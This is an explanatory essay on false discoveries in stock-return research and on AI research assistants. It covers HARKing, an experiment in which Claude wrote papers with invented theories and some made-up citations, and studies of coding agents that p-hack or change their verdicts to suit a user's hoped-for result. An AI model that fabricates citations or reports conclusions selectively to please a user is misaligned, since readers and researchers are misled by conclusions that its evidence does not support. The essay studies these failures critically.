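The last term is hard to measure because journals rarely publish the signals that failed. Chen therefore used signals that a computer had generated without any theory, for which all the results are available, including the failures. Chen, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Tom Zimmermann had turned 242 accounting variables into about 29,300 such signals by mechanically forming ratios and growth measures. If none of them predicted returns, about 1,465 would pass by luck. With equal weighting, about 9,500 passed, or 32.5%, so luck can explain at most about 15% of those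 that passed. Two other teams had mined accounting data in different ways, and across the three exercises at least 20% of signals generally passed. That pass rate gives a bound of 25%, which is the basis for Chen's main claim that at least 75% of published findings are true.

The calculation is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that all the signals are false. If they were, 38.3% would have t-statistics between −0.5 and 0.5, but only 21.5% did. False signals can therefore make up at most 56% of the total (21.5 ÷ 38.3), which lowers the bound from 15% to about 9%.

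The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The t-statistics are calculated correctly, so that false signals really do pass about 5% of the time.
- The signals are not so closely related that thousands of them could pass together through one piece of luck. Chen ran simulations that preserved the correlations between the mined signals, and the bound held.
- Researchers find significant signals at least as often as a computer that searches without theory.
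- Each signal gets one test.

The third assumption seems reasonable, but Chen reached a similar answer without it by extrapolating from published t-statistics to unpublished ones. He assumed that t-statistics keep getting more common closer to zero, following an exponential curve, which implies many unpublished failures. Data from five teams gave bounds on the share of false findings between 10% and 32%.

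The fourth assumption is more doubtful. If an author tries ten closely related versions of a false idea and publishes the best one, the idea has perhaps a 13% chance of passing, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9. Dividing 13% by 32.5% raises the bound from 15% to 40%. But many anomalies pass by too wide a margin for a little p-hacking to explain. Of the 207 in Chen and Zimmermann's 2022 review, 74 had t-statistics above 4. A researcher testing false signals would need about 16,000 independent tries to get one result that extreme.

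Weighting matters more: when Chen switched to value-weighted raw returns, only 10.7% of the mined signals passed, and the simple bound rose to 47% and the tighter one to 41%. With alphas from the capital asset pricing model, the bounds were 29% and 22%. All four bounds still allow the conclusion that most findings are true. But for the larger companies that Hou and colleagues care about, the false discovery rate could be much higher than the 9% figure suggests. Because the bounds are upper limits, the rate could also be well below them.

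### Why the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute is about what counts as failure. Hou and colleagues count an anomaly as failed if it isn't significant in their test, but a true effect can easily miss significance. If every anomaly were real and the test had 35% power, 65% would fail and none would be false. Chen makes the same objection to Harvey, Liu and Zhu, who in 2016 proposed a t-statistic hurdle of about 3 and concluded that most findings in the field were likely false. By his calculation, their estimates imply a false discovery rate of about 9%. Jensen and colleagues also followed anomalies that passed their Bayesian test but failed a stricter correction. As a group, these earned strongly significant returns after the original samples ended.

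Microcaps explain fewer of the failures than Hou and colleagues suggested. When the team used the original sample periods, weighted stocks equally and did not limit the influence of microcaps, 43% of the anomalies still failed. Chen and Zimmermann conclude that microcaps account for only about a third of the failures. They attribute much of the rest to anomalies that had never been clearly significant and to changes that Hou and colleagues had made to the original definitions.

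Weighting and trading costs affect whether a real pattern is of any use. In Chen and Zimmermann's data, value weighting cuts the average return by roughly 35%, and re-sorting stocks once a year instead of monthly cuts it by 25%. Chen and Mihail Velikov found that the gap between buying and selling prices eliminates most of the return that remains after publication. An investor could reasonably call such an anomaly a failure, but it isn't a false discovery, because the return existed before costs. Economists may still learn something from it about how markets set prices.

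The hardest question is whether anomalies faded because the original results were lucky or because traders exploited them. Chen and Zimmermann found that average returns were about 25% lower three years after the original samples ended, 40% lower after five years and 50% lower after ten. The effect of luck should disappear within months, since an anomaly's return in one month barely predicts its return a few months later. They attribute only about 12 percentage points of the decline to publication bias, and the rest to real changes in the market.

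Jensen and colleagues' results leave more room for data mining. Their model implies that an extra percentage point of alpha in the original sample should go with about 0.9 points outside it. In the years after the sample, the figure was only 0.26, and they acknowledge that the highest alphas may have been data-mined or traded away. In the years before the sample, the figure was 0.57. Trading on publications can't explain that shortfall, because nobody could have read the research yet. Chen and Zimmermann argue that the conditions behind many anomalies, such as an abundance of small, illiquid stocks, were less common in earlier decades. That is plausible, but data mining would also weaken returns outside the original sample.

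On balance, the evidence favours Chen's view that most published anomalies probably reflected real differences in average returns during the periods studied, at least when small stocks are included. But Hou and colleagues are right that far fewer are large enough, or common enough among big companies, to matter much to investors.

### What carries over to other sciences

The anomalies literature is an exception to the idea that easily generated hypotheses are mostly false. By Chen's calculation, at least 44% of the equally weighted signals that a computer generated without theory were real. With a base rate that high, even a crude search produces mostly true discoveries. An AI agent searching the same accounts would benefit from the same base rate, but one searching for rare effects would not. If only 1% of hypotheses were true and tests had 80% power, 5.75% would pass, and Chen's bound would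 allow up to 87% of those discoveries to be false.

In any field with a large public dataset, an AI agent could use the same method, running all the simple tests and comparing the share that pass with the 5% expected from luck. But the bound accounts only for chance, like the correction that Suchak and colleagues applied to the NHANES papers on depression. This limitation matters less in finance, where a researcher who claims an anomaly needs to show only that a portfolio earned a certain return, whatever the reason. In NHANES, age and poverty are related to so many other variables that the bound could be low even if most of the causal interpretations were wrong.

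The reassuring results may not extend far, even within finance. Chen and Zimmermann also looked at attempts to predict the return of the whole stock market, where there is only one return per month to study instead of returns on thousands of stocks. Of 21 predictors that had worked in the original papers, only 10 predicted returns in the same direction when other researchers retested them. Six were significant at the 0.05 level and none at the 0.01 level. Chen and Zimmermann add that research on individual stocks is probably less prone to publication bias than other areas because it uses widely available data and standard methods.

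Most fields also lack finance's free supply of new data, and even in finance it can take a long time to accumulate enough. A standard error of 0.20 percentage points over 323 months becomes about 0.48 points over the 56 months before publication. An anomaly with a true return of 0.43% a month, roughly the original average less 26%, would have an expected t-statistic of only 0.9 over those 56 months. Reaching an expected t-statistic of 2 would take about 23 years. McLean and Pontiff could measure the decline because they pooled 97 anomalies, but pooling can't show which of the 97 were false. If AI research assistants produced thousands of new anomalies next year, monthly data could fairly soon show how well they did on average, but it would take decades to judge most of them individually.

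Most other fields also have no equivalent of the traders who can erode a true anomaly after publication. If vitamin D affects mood, for example, publishing that finding doesn't weaken the effect. When an association in a health survey disappears in later waves, the population or the measurements may have changed, but chance or bias in the original study is a much more likely explanation than it would be for a stock-market anomaly.

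## Explanations invented after the result

Papers that report an anomaly in stock returns usually also offer an explanation, such as that the stocks carry a risk investors want to be paid for, or that investors misread some item in the accounts. Readers tend to trust a pattern more when it comes with a reason, which is sensible as long as real effects are easier to explain than flukes. But an AI research assistant may be able to explain both equally easily.

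### What counts as HARKing

In *HARKing* (1998), the psychologist Norbert Kerr introduced the term for presenting a hypothesis "based on or informed by one's results" as if one had held it beforehand. Suppose the trial of the tutoring app covered ten schools and found no overall benefit, but pupils at the one rural school did significantly better with the app. If the researchers report all of this, they have done exploratory work, and readers know to wait for a second trial. If they open the paper with a theory of why tutoring apps should help rural pupils, and leave out the other nine schools, they are HARKing. Even if the app does nothing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten schools will show a significant difference.

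The theory doesn't change the data, but it misleads readers about two terms in the formula for the false discovery rate. They underestimate the effective significance level because they don't know about the other nine comparisons. They overestimate the prior odds that the hypothesis was true because they assume somebody had grounds for proposing it.

Kerr suspected that HARKing does more harm than good but acknowledged that the question was open. In *The Costs of HARKing*, Rubin (2022) examined twelve harms that Kerr had proposed and argued that they were misconceived, had other causes, lacked evidence or ignored existing checks such as peer review and public access to data. His point about other causes has some merit. In the tutoring example, most of the harm comes from hiding nine schools, which would do much the same harm in a paper with no theory.

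*When Does HARKing Hurt?* distinguishes three forms of the practice: inventing a theory to fit the results, searching the literature afterwards for an existing hypothesis that fits, and leaving out hypotheses that the results did not support. AI makes the literature search especially easy, because a model can find a respectable precedent for a result in seconds.

### Does it matter which came first?

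Philosophers of science have long argued about whether designing a theory to fit data changes how much those data support it. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, calls a designed fit accommodation and any other fit prediction. By this definition, a theory can predict data that were already known. Astronomers knew about the slow drift of Mercury's orbit well before Einstein explained it, but many people still say he predicted it, because it seems to have played no part in how he built his theory. With a language model it is harder to tell what played a part, since its training text may include published studies of the data it is about to analyse.

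In the nineteenth century, William Whewell argued that a theory can't predict a surprising fact by chance, and John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) also quotes John Maynard Keynes, who thought the special value of prediction was "altogether imaginary". He pointed out that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it. That reason and the fit with the data support the hypothesis, and a lucky guess gains no extra support from being made before the data were seen.

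By Keynes's standard, an AI-written explanation is no weaker because it was written after the result. Readers should ask what independent support it has, such as earlier experiments showing that investors overlook the accounting item in question. But they can no longer take a confidently stated hypothesis as a sign that such support exists.

The philosopher Ronald Giere took the opposite view, that data used to build a hypothesis can't support it because those data could not have refuted it. Colin Howson answered with the example of an urn of black and white tickets. If 300 of 1,000 random draws are black, a statistician will estimate that between 27% and 33% of the tickets are black. She built that hypothesis entirely from the data, and the data support it very well.

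A thought experiment by Patrick Maher challenges Keynes's view. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down the same 100 results in advance, and the first 99 tosses come out exactly as written. Both people make the same prediction about the last toss from the same evidence, but most of us would trust the second person's far more. Maher's explanation is that 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method, whereas anyone can recite what they have seen.

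An AI that explains results it has already read hasn't shown that it could have predicted them. Running many AI agents can make even a correct prediction misleading. If 1,000 agents each guess ten coin tosses at random, there is about a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right. A reader who sees only a successful agent's guesses will greatly overestimate its ability to predict.

*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) gives a different reason for valuing prediction. Overfitting means fitting a model so closely to one dataset that it captures the noise along with the pattern. A formula with twelve adjustable numbers can match twelve monthly returns exactly and still forecast the thirteenth badly. Someone who didn't use the data can't have overfitted them, so a successful prediction is a good sign that the theory wasn't built by overfitting.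 Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation, or building a theory to fit known data, is defective only when researchers don't guard against overfitting in some other way. When an AI explains mined signals, that guard is needed in the mining. Any overfitting happened when the computer chose the signal, and rewriting the paper's introduction doesn't change what the signal forecasts.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, judges the evidence for a claim by how severely the claim was tested. A claim has passed a severe test if the procedure would very probably have given a result that fit the claim less well had the claim been false. The estimate from the urn passes such a test, because the true share falls outside its margin of three percentage points only about one time in twenty. A hidden search makes a test less severe because it raises the chance that a false claim will pass.

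A typical anomaly paper claims that certain stocks earned higher returns and that they did so because investors fear a particular risk. Mayo's standard helps separate these two claims. The first could have failed its test, but the second has passed no test if the author, or the AI, would have written an explanation for any result.

### 288 papers from 96 signals

Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, automated the whole sequence from data mining to finished papers, partly as a warning. They had a computer combine accounting variables into 31,460 candidate signals and then filtered them:

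| Filter | Signals left |
|---|---|
| All candidates | 31,460 |
| Duplicates removed | 29,315 |
| At least 30 stocks at every date | 25,852 |
| Data available up to December 2023 | 19,834 |
| At least 360 months of data | 17,074 |
| Significant return with stocks sorted into tenths, equal weights | 7,102 |
| Also significant with stocks sorted into fifths | 1,249 |
| Also with size cut-offs from the New York Stock Exchange | 808 |
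| Also with value weighting | 640 |
| Also after adjusting for six known risk factors | 183 |
| Also after allowing for the most similar known anomalies | 96 |

The version in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2026), gives the final number as 95.

The team used language models only after filtering the signals. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo named each signal, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote a paper from a standard report of the signal's test results. The team instructed Claude to include about 300 words of hypothesis development, with economic mechanisms and a citation for each claim. Some of the citations were made up. The team generated 288 papers under the fictional author name I. M. Harking, three for each signal, with three different theories for identical results.

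In a summary for a Harvard Law School website, Novy-Marx and Velikov report that the explanations often came from quite different strands of finance. One version was based on investors' errors, for example, and another on risk. The data work took about a day, and each paper took less than a minute.

An explanation is evidence for a finding only if it is easier to come up with for a real effect than for a fluke. In the earlier scenario, 80 of the 125 findings are true and 45 are false. Suppose journals require a convincing explanation, and human authors can think of one for 90% of the true findings but only 30% of the false ones. About 72 true findings and 14 false ones pass, so the false share falls from 36% to 16%. If an AI can explain all 125 convincingly, they all pass and the false share stays at 36%. The 90% and 30% are invented, since nobody has measured the real rates.

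The experiment makes the second outcome likely but doesn't quite prove it, because Claude only had to explain signals that had passed every test. A better experiment would give Claude pure noise, or real results with the signs reversed, and check whether experts found the explanations any less convincing. In the 2025 version, Novy-Marx and Velikov were still planning to have finance professors judge the theories.

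The signals' names already suggest that an explanation can sound plausible with little substance. One signal is the change in a company's common stock divided by its cost of goods sold. GPT-3.5-turbo called it the "Inventory Efficiency Ratio", although the formula doesn't include inventory and the instructions had ruled out the word "ratio". Both models are now long out of date, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes, so readers would lose one of the easier ways to spot an empty explanation.

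The signals themselves may still be real. Of the 17,074 signals tested, 41.6% passed the first statistical test, compared with the 5% expected by luck. By Chen's method, at most about 12% of the 7,102 that passed were false. The later hurdles removed nearly all of them, but a signal that failed there may still be real, because the last two hurdles, for instance, mostly test whether a signal adds anything to what researchers already know.

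The share of false signals among the final 96 is harder to limit. About 850 signals could pass the first test by luck, and because all six tests use the same price history, a signal that passes one by luck is more likely than usual to pass another. The filters were strict about robustness, but each used the ordinary t-statistic cutoff of 1.96, without adjusting for the thousands of signals searched.

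### Did theory protect finance before AI?

If economic explanations kept out flukes, anomalies that came with one should have held up better than patterns a computer found blindly. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) tested this in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* with 173 published predictors. For each one, they searched the roughly 29,000 mechanically generated signals that Chen had used for his bound and selected those with a t-statistic above 2 over the same years and with the same weighting, typically about 6,000. They then rescaled all the returns to average 1% a month in the original sample and compared the returns after it.

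The published predictors and the mined signals both kept about half of their returns, with the published predictors ahead by only about 0.02 percentage points a month. The result was similar when the team matched signals more closely on their original returns and t-statistics, and when they dropped mined signals that tended to move with the published one.

Even the two most famous anomalies had no clear advantage over mined signals. Buying stocks that are cheap relative to their accounting value earned about 0.61% a month after the original sample ended, while 163 mined signals with a similar record earned 0.65%. Momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning, did better, earning 0.72% against 0.52% for its mined counterparts.

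The computer also found many of the same ideas as researchers. In data from 1963 to 1980, the strongest signals involved companies that had invested heavily, borrowed, issued shares or built up inventories. Researchers published papers on these patterns years or decades later. Signals based on the change in common stock gave the strongest results, and they kept about two thirds of their average return from 1981 to 2004 and about one third after that.

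This is a reason to think that many of Novy-Marx and Velikov's signals are real, though less varied than their names suggest. Of the 95 signals listed in the 2025 version, 37 are changes in common stock divided by various accounting items, and 22 are changes in long-term debt issuance. The pipeline produced three papers per signal, so changes in common stock alone led to 111 papers, each with its own theory.

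Data mining fails when the data contain nothing to find. Chen and colleagues also built 3,160 portfolios from the letters in companies' ticker symbols, for example by buying stocks whose symbols begin with A and selling those that begin with B. The portfolios that looked significant later earned roughly nothing. The search through accounting data was almost ten times as large and gave far better results, as expected if the base rate matters more than the number of tests.

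The original papers attributed 34 of the 173 predictors to risk and 105 to mispricing, and took no side on the other 34. The risk-based predictors lost about 66% of their returns after the original samples, compared with 43% for the others, although the difference was only marginally significant. Some economists had hoped that risk-based predictors would be the most durable, since a reward for bearing risk should survive publication. Six predictors rested on elaborate mathematical models calibrated to real data, and on average these did worst. Six is too few to conclude that careful modelling does harm, but there was no sign that it helped.

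An important weakness of the comparison is that investors can read a published paper and trade on it, whereas nobody had publicized the mined signals. If trading weakened the published predictors more, they may have started with fewer flukes and still ended up performing the same as the mined ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate the causes of the decline.

The study also covers only the theorizing in papers published between 1973 and 2016. According to Novy-Marx and Velikov, referees and editors often demand an "economic story" from authors who have simply found something interesting in the data. To some extent, the study therefore compared data mining with data mining plus HARKing. It is good evidence that the theories in published finance papers added little, but it doesn't show how well theories would have done if researchers had committed to them before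 looking at the data.

### What a theory fixed beforehand can do

Chen and colleagues reject the common argument that theory helps by limiting the number of signals researchers can try. In their model, theory helps only if it steers researchers towards signals whose returns last, and neither the size of the search nor whether the theory came before the data matters. They add that physicists developed quantum mechanics to fit puzzling measurements they already had.

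The arithmetic partly supports them, because the false discovery rate doesn't depend on the number of hypotheses tested. But trying ten closely related versions of each hypothesis and reporting the best raises the rate, from 36% to about 56% in the earlier example. A theory that specifies in advance exactly what to measure would prevent that rise, even if its hypotheses were no more likely than average to be true.

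It also helps if the theory predicts the direction of the effect. The usual 5% significance level is split between the two directions, so a false hypothesis has only a 2.5% chance of producing a significant result in the predicted direction. In the starting scenario, that cuts the number of false findings from 45 to about 22 and their share from 36% to 22%. A researcher who asks an AI to explain the result afterwards loses this benefit, because the AI can write a theory for either direction.

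New evidence can still support a theory written after the result. Novy-Marx and Velikov propose judging economic explanations partly by the new predictions they make beyond the findings they were written to explain. For example, if investors' errors cause an anomaly, its returns should be concentrated around earnings announcements, when investors learn they were wrong. If the cause is risk, trading on the anomaly should lose money in bad times. Suppose such a prediction comes true 80% of the time when the explanation is right and 5% when it is wrong. A single success then multiplies the odds in favour of the explanation by 16.

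The prediction has to be about results the AI hasn't seen. Claude's reports already covered many tests, so if it "predicted" in a paper that a signal would also work among large companies, it might only be repeating what it had read. Researchers would also have to commit to their predictions before looking at the results and report the ones that failed, since an AI can write twenty predictions as easily as one.

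## Choosing among defensible analyses

A researcher who commits in advance to the theory that immigration lowers public support for the welfare state must still decide which countries to compare, whether to count all immigrants or only recent arrivals, and which survey questions to use to measure support. Each decision may have several defensible options, and her estimate can depend on which ones she picks.

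### How one question becomes many analyses

Even a few choices can produce many different analyses. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, consider whether the market for a European stock-index future became more efficient over time. They list seven common choices, such as how to measure efficiency and whether to drop the start and end of the trading day. Each choice has two to five options, so there are 1,440 possible analyses of the same trades.

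Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed in *False-Positive Psychology* how much this freedom can increase false positives. They simulated experiments with no real effect and let the researcher use four common kinds of flexibility, such as choosing between two outcome measures or adding participants after a nonsignificant result. At least one analysis was significant in 61% of the experiments, instead of 5%.

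An AI agent can try far more variations. Suppose it runs 100 specifications on a false hypothesis. If their t-statistics have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the chance that at least one is significant is about 22%. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 78%. In the earlier scenario where 10% of hypotheses are true, even with a correlation of 0.9, the share of false findings would rise from 36% to about 68%.

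A p-value can mislead even if the researcher runs only one test. Suppose 12 pupils in the tutoring trial changed schools during the year. The researcher could keep them because they were assigned to their groups by the draw, or leave them out because they hardly used the app. She notices that the benefit looks clearer without them, becomes convinced that they should be left out, and runs a single test. If the benefit had looked clearer with them, she would probably have been convinced that they should be kept. Gelman and Loken (2013) called this the "garden of forking paths" and stressed that it can happen even when a researcher states her hypothesis beforehand. The researcher in this example hasn't tried to deceive anyone or made an error that a referee could point to. But her p-value is too low because it doesn't account for the tests she would have run if the data had been different.

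Researchers may also prefer a null result. *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (Bryan et al., 2019) warns of "null hacking" by those who repeat a well-known study and will get more attention if it fails to replicate.

A little p-hacking can make published estimates more accurate on average. If the tutoring app truly adds 2 points and journals publish only significant benefits, the average published estimate is about 3.7 points. Suppose every researcher with an estimate between 2 and 2.8 points adjusts the analysis until it just reaches significance. More small estimates are then published, and the average falls to about 3.3. Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, prove that small adjustments have this effect when journals strongly favour significant results. They estimate that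 p-hacking may have reduced the bias by as much as 54% in research on behavioural nudges, but increased it by 27% in research on development aid.

The adjustments would still increase false findings by a larger factor than true ones. In the same example, the chance of a published benefit would roughly triple, from 2.5% to about 8%, for an app that does nothing, but would less than double, from 29% to 50%, for an app that adds 2 points.

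### What human teams did with the same data

Researchers measured this kind of disagreement among people before they measured it among AI systems. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players to almost three times the odds. Allen and Peterson (2026) report in *Intelligence Without Integrity* that neither the teams' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained the spread.

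Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The teams' estimates of the effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

The teams' prior beliefs seem to have had some influence. The original study found only a weak link between these beliefs and the teams' results, but Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the data in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* and found a clearer one. The teams took different approaches, either of which a referee could accept. Those that opposed immigration tended to measure the total number of immigrants and compare fewer countries, while those that favoured it more often measured new arrivals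 and compared more countries.

Using AI agents can fix two weaknesses in these studies. Nobody can randomly assign political beliefs to human researchers, and human teams rarely record the analyses they tried and dropped.

### Telling an agent what to find

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, ran coding agents 640 times on four published null results. Ordinary requests and hints at a preferred direction moved the estimates little, but some explicit requests led agents to search for inflated estimates.

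Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found the same pattern in a larger experiment. They ran agents 4,946 times on three datasets: the red-card data, a randomised trial of AI help for programmers, and US election surveys. They specified exactly which quantity to estimate and varied the instructions, from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging a search for support. The share of agents that judged the hypothesis supported differed between those two extremes by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the programming trial. Describing the hypothesis as plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference.

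A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run, including the code and intermediate results, and passed 3,303 runs, or 67%. It rejected more than half of the runs with confirmation-seeking instructions and about a fifth of the others. Removing the rejected runs reduced the difference in results between the instructions but did not eliminate it.

Neither experiment shows which answers were right. Allen and Peterson solved this problem by simulating prices at 50 hospitals, some of which merged, and building in increases of 7% to 10% in three of the six departments. They then asked 14 models to estimate the effect of the mergers. Some prompts were neutral, while others said the user wanted to show that prices had risen or that they had not. Across 2,160 responses, including some about a relabelled version of the data, the models that were most accurate under neutral prompts tended to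 move furthest from the truth when the user wanted to show no effect.

The experiment is evidence against choosing an AI research assistant only by its accuracy on neutral questions, since researchers often have a result they would like to see. But it covered only fourteen models and one simulated problem, which is not enough to establish a general law. Stability is also of little use in a model that gives the wrong answer regardless.

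*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's estimates from its verdict on the hypothesis. Claude Code and Codex each analysed the immigration question 20 times under each instruction. When the prompt included a strong belief that immigration reduces support for social policy, neither the average estimates nor the verdicts changed detectably. When the prompt asked for the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code's verdicts supporting it rose from 10% to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. The share for Codex rose only from 15% to 25%.

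An agent can reverse its conclusion this way because it has to turn many estimates into one answer. Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run under neutral instructions, and most were not significant. Its plan might include a rule for combining them, such as declaring support only if at least four of six outcomes showed a significant negative effect. Half of its conclusions cited a rule from the plan under neutral instructions, but only two in twenty did when it was asked to find support. One run instead declared support because 16 of its 18 main estimates were in the expected direction, whether or not they were significant.

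The pressure had almost no effect on the coefficients. But a false discovery is a false claim, and most readers remember the conclusion rather than the coefficients. A reader with the full table of estimates could at least see that the conclusion doesn't match them.

### A stated belief can be enough

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs without asking for any particular result. They chose four disputed questions about the effects of immigration on support for the welfare state, of coffee on health, of social media on teenagers' mental health, and of the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body mass index. For each question, they wrote two short descriptions of researchers with opposite views and gave each description to 20 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6. All agents working on the same question had the same data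 and the same instruction to analyse them rigorously.

Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds. It could see all its earlier results throughout, and at the end it chose one of the 100 specifications as its finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

On all four questions, the agents' findings leaned towards their assigned beliefs. On immigration, the average gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views. But the agents differed far more in statistical significance, with the two sides' average t-statistics 5.7 apart, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

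To test whether the two groups of agents would reach different results even without a real effect, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any systematic link with attitudes to welfare. The groups still differed, because the agents were choosing among chance patterns, and the gap was about 40% as large as on the real data.

In the logs, the two sides had nearly identical results in the first round. The gap grew as the agents decided what to try next, and again when they picked a final result. In one example, agents on both sides found a small negative association between immigration and support for welfare, and each responded in a way that a careful economist might. The anti-immigration agent treated the association as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between countries had caused it and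 added controls.

Reviewers found little wrong with most of the analyses. An AI reviewer, running on a different company's model, judged 137 of the 160 final analyses (86%) free of major methodological errors. Miao and colleagues also had three people with PhD-level statistical training review each of 40 analyses, and a majority of the three passed 31 of them (78%).

These pass rates don't prove that the analyses were sound. The human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly, and the review question set a low standard. Both kinds of reviewer saw only a summary of the final specification, and none of the other 99. Bertran and colleagues' auditor could see the whole search, which may help explain why it rejected so many confirmation-seeking runs. Referees who see only the finished paper have little chance of detecting this kind of selection.

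### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose measuring how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have reported. For a p-value, the analysis stays fixed and the data vary. For their m-value, short for multiverse value, the data stay fixed and the analysis varies:

m-value = 2 × the smaller of (share of defensible analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

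The doubling puts the m-value on the same scale as a two-sided p-value. If someone picked an analysis at random from the defensible ones, its m-value would be below 0.05 about 5% of the time. A small m-value therefore means the result lies far out in one tail.

The hard part is finding out what the other analyses would have shown. Statisticians already do this with multiverse analysis, which runs many reasonable combinations of choices, but someone used to have to list the combinations by hand. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica (2026) observes that it is now trivial to have a coding agent turn any paper into such an analysis.

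Miao and colleagues built the comparison set for the immigration question by running 20 agents with pro-immigration views, 20 with anti-immigration views and 20 with no stated view. The agents logged about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed an AI review. The set cost about $100, far less than recruiting dozens of research teams, and can be used for every claim about the same question and data.

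The researchers then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the 42 human teams with a clear position on immigration. One analysis had a t-statistic of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03, which means that about 66 of the 4,392 agent specifications were at least as negative. Of the human analyses, 13.5% had m-values below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random choice. The share was 40% among the significant human results and 16.7% among the agents' significant results.

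Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial selective reporting, but there are other possible explanations. About 20% of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried. The agents' analyses had also gone through AI repair and review, whereas the human ones had not. If some human teams underestimated their standard errors, their t-statistics would look extreme even without selective reporting.

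The m-value can also miss a great deal of p-hacking. It is better at catching researchers who report the most extreme result they can find than those who stop at the first significant one. The middle 95% of the agents' t-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so a researcher who tried 100 specifications and stopped at a t-statistic of −2.1 would have a significant result and an unremarkable m-value. A researcher who searched for a null result on this question would also have an unremarkable m-value, because zero is well inside the range.

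Part of the problem is the choice of comparison set. Two thirds of the agents had strong views, and all of them could use their earlier results to choose later analyses. Miao and colleagues included opposing views to reach analyses that a neutral agent might never try. But the extra selection probably produces more extreme results in both directions, which makes a p-hacked result look more ordinary. A different mix of agents would give different m-values, so readers can learn little from an m-value without a description of how it was produced.

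The range of estimates across analyses may be more useful than any one m-value. On this question, the range was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis, so anyone who saw it would know not to rely on one t-statistic, whichever side had reported it.

### When most agents share a bias

An analysis can be typical because most agents make the same mistake. Suppose that 98 of 100 agent specifications on vitamin D and depression left out diet and found a clear link. Suppose also that the two that adjusted for diet found no link, like the more thorough NHANES analysis. A result from the middle of the 98 would have an m-value near 1. The better analysis, which adjusted for diet, would have an m-value of 0.04, and a reader might suspect its author of null hacking.

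There is good evidence that agents share habits. Alizadeh and colleagues compared individual models across 174 choices and found that Claude Code and Codex resembled each other more than either resembled the human teams. Both also drew on a narrower range of country samples than people did. As one robustness check, Miao and colleagues rebuilt their comparison set with Codex and got very similar m-values. Shared habits weaken this check, because two agents can agree by having learned the same conventions as well as by both being right.

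Huang and colleagues found that AI agents can differ greatly from human researchers in their analyses. They ran GPT-5.2 on a task that 164 human teams had already completed, and obtained 158 sets of results. The agents mostly chose the same kind of statistical model as each other and rarely removed outliers or the start and end of the trading day. Their results were usually less spread out than the human teams' results, and on the more complex questions they were also centred on different values.

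Huang and colleagues matched each analysis to the nearest of their 1,440 standard ones. After this matching, the agents and the human teams differed most on market efficiency. The median estimate was a rise of 3.5% a year for the agents and a fall of 4.8% for the human teams. At least a quarter of the human estimates were lower than the lowest agent estimate. If these agents had supplied the comparison set, all of those human analyses would have had an m-value of zero.

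The agents may have been closer to the truth, since some of the human choices implied falls of more than 100,000% a year, which makes no sense. Huang and colleagues decline to say which side was right. Opposing personas would probably have widened the agents' range too. An m-value can't show which side was right, because it compares a result with common practice among agents, not with the truth. Adding human analyses to the comparison set would help, but Miao and colleagues wanted to avoid the expense of recruiting human teams.

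### Why the experiments disagree

Some of these experiments make agents look careful by default, and others make them look very easy to sway:

| Experiment | Models | Effect of a stated belief | Effect of asking for a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asher and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex | Modest | Depended on the framing |
| Bertran and colleagues | Two Claude 4.5 and two Qwen3 models | Modest | Large |
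| Allen and Peterson | 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Not tested | Large for the most accurate models |
| Miao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeated with GPT-5.4 | Large | Not tested |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | None detected | Large for Claude's verdicts, small for GPT-5.5's |

The sharpest conflict is over stated beliefs, and differences in design probably explain part of it. Miao and colleagues made every agent fit 100 specifications and choose one. Their agents barely differed in the first round, so an agent that stopped after a few sensible analyses might have shown little bias. Alizadeh and colleagues let the agents decide how many analyses to run and then averaged all the estimates from each run, so their main comparison could not detect bias in choosing one estimate to report. But their agents' verdicts didn't move much either,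 though with 20 runs per group the study could have missed a moderate shift.

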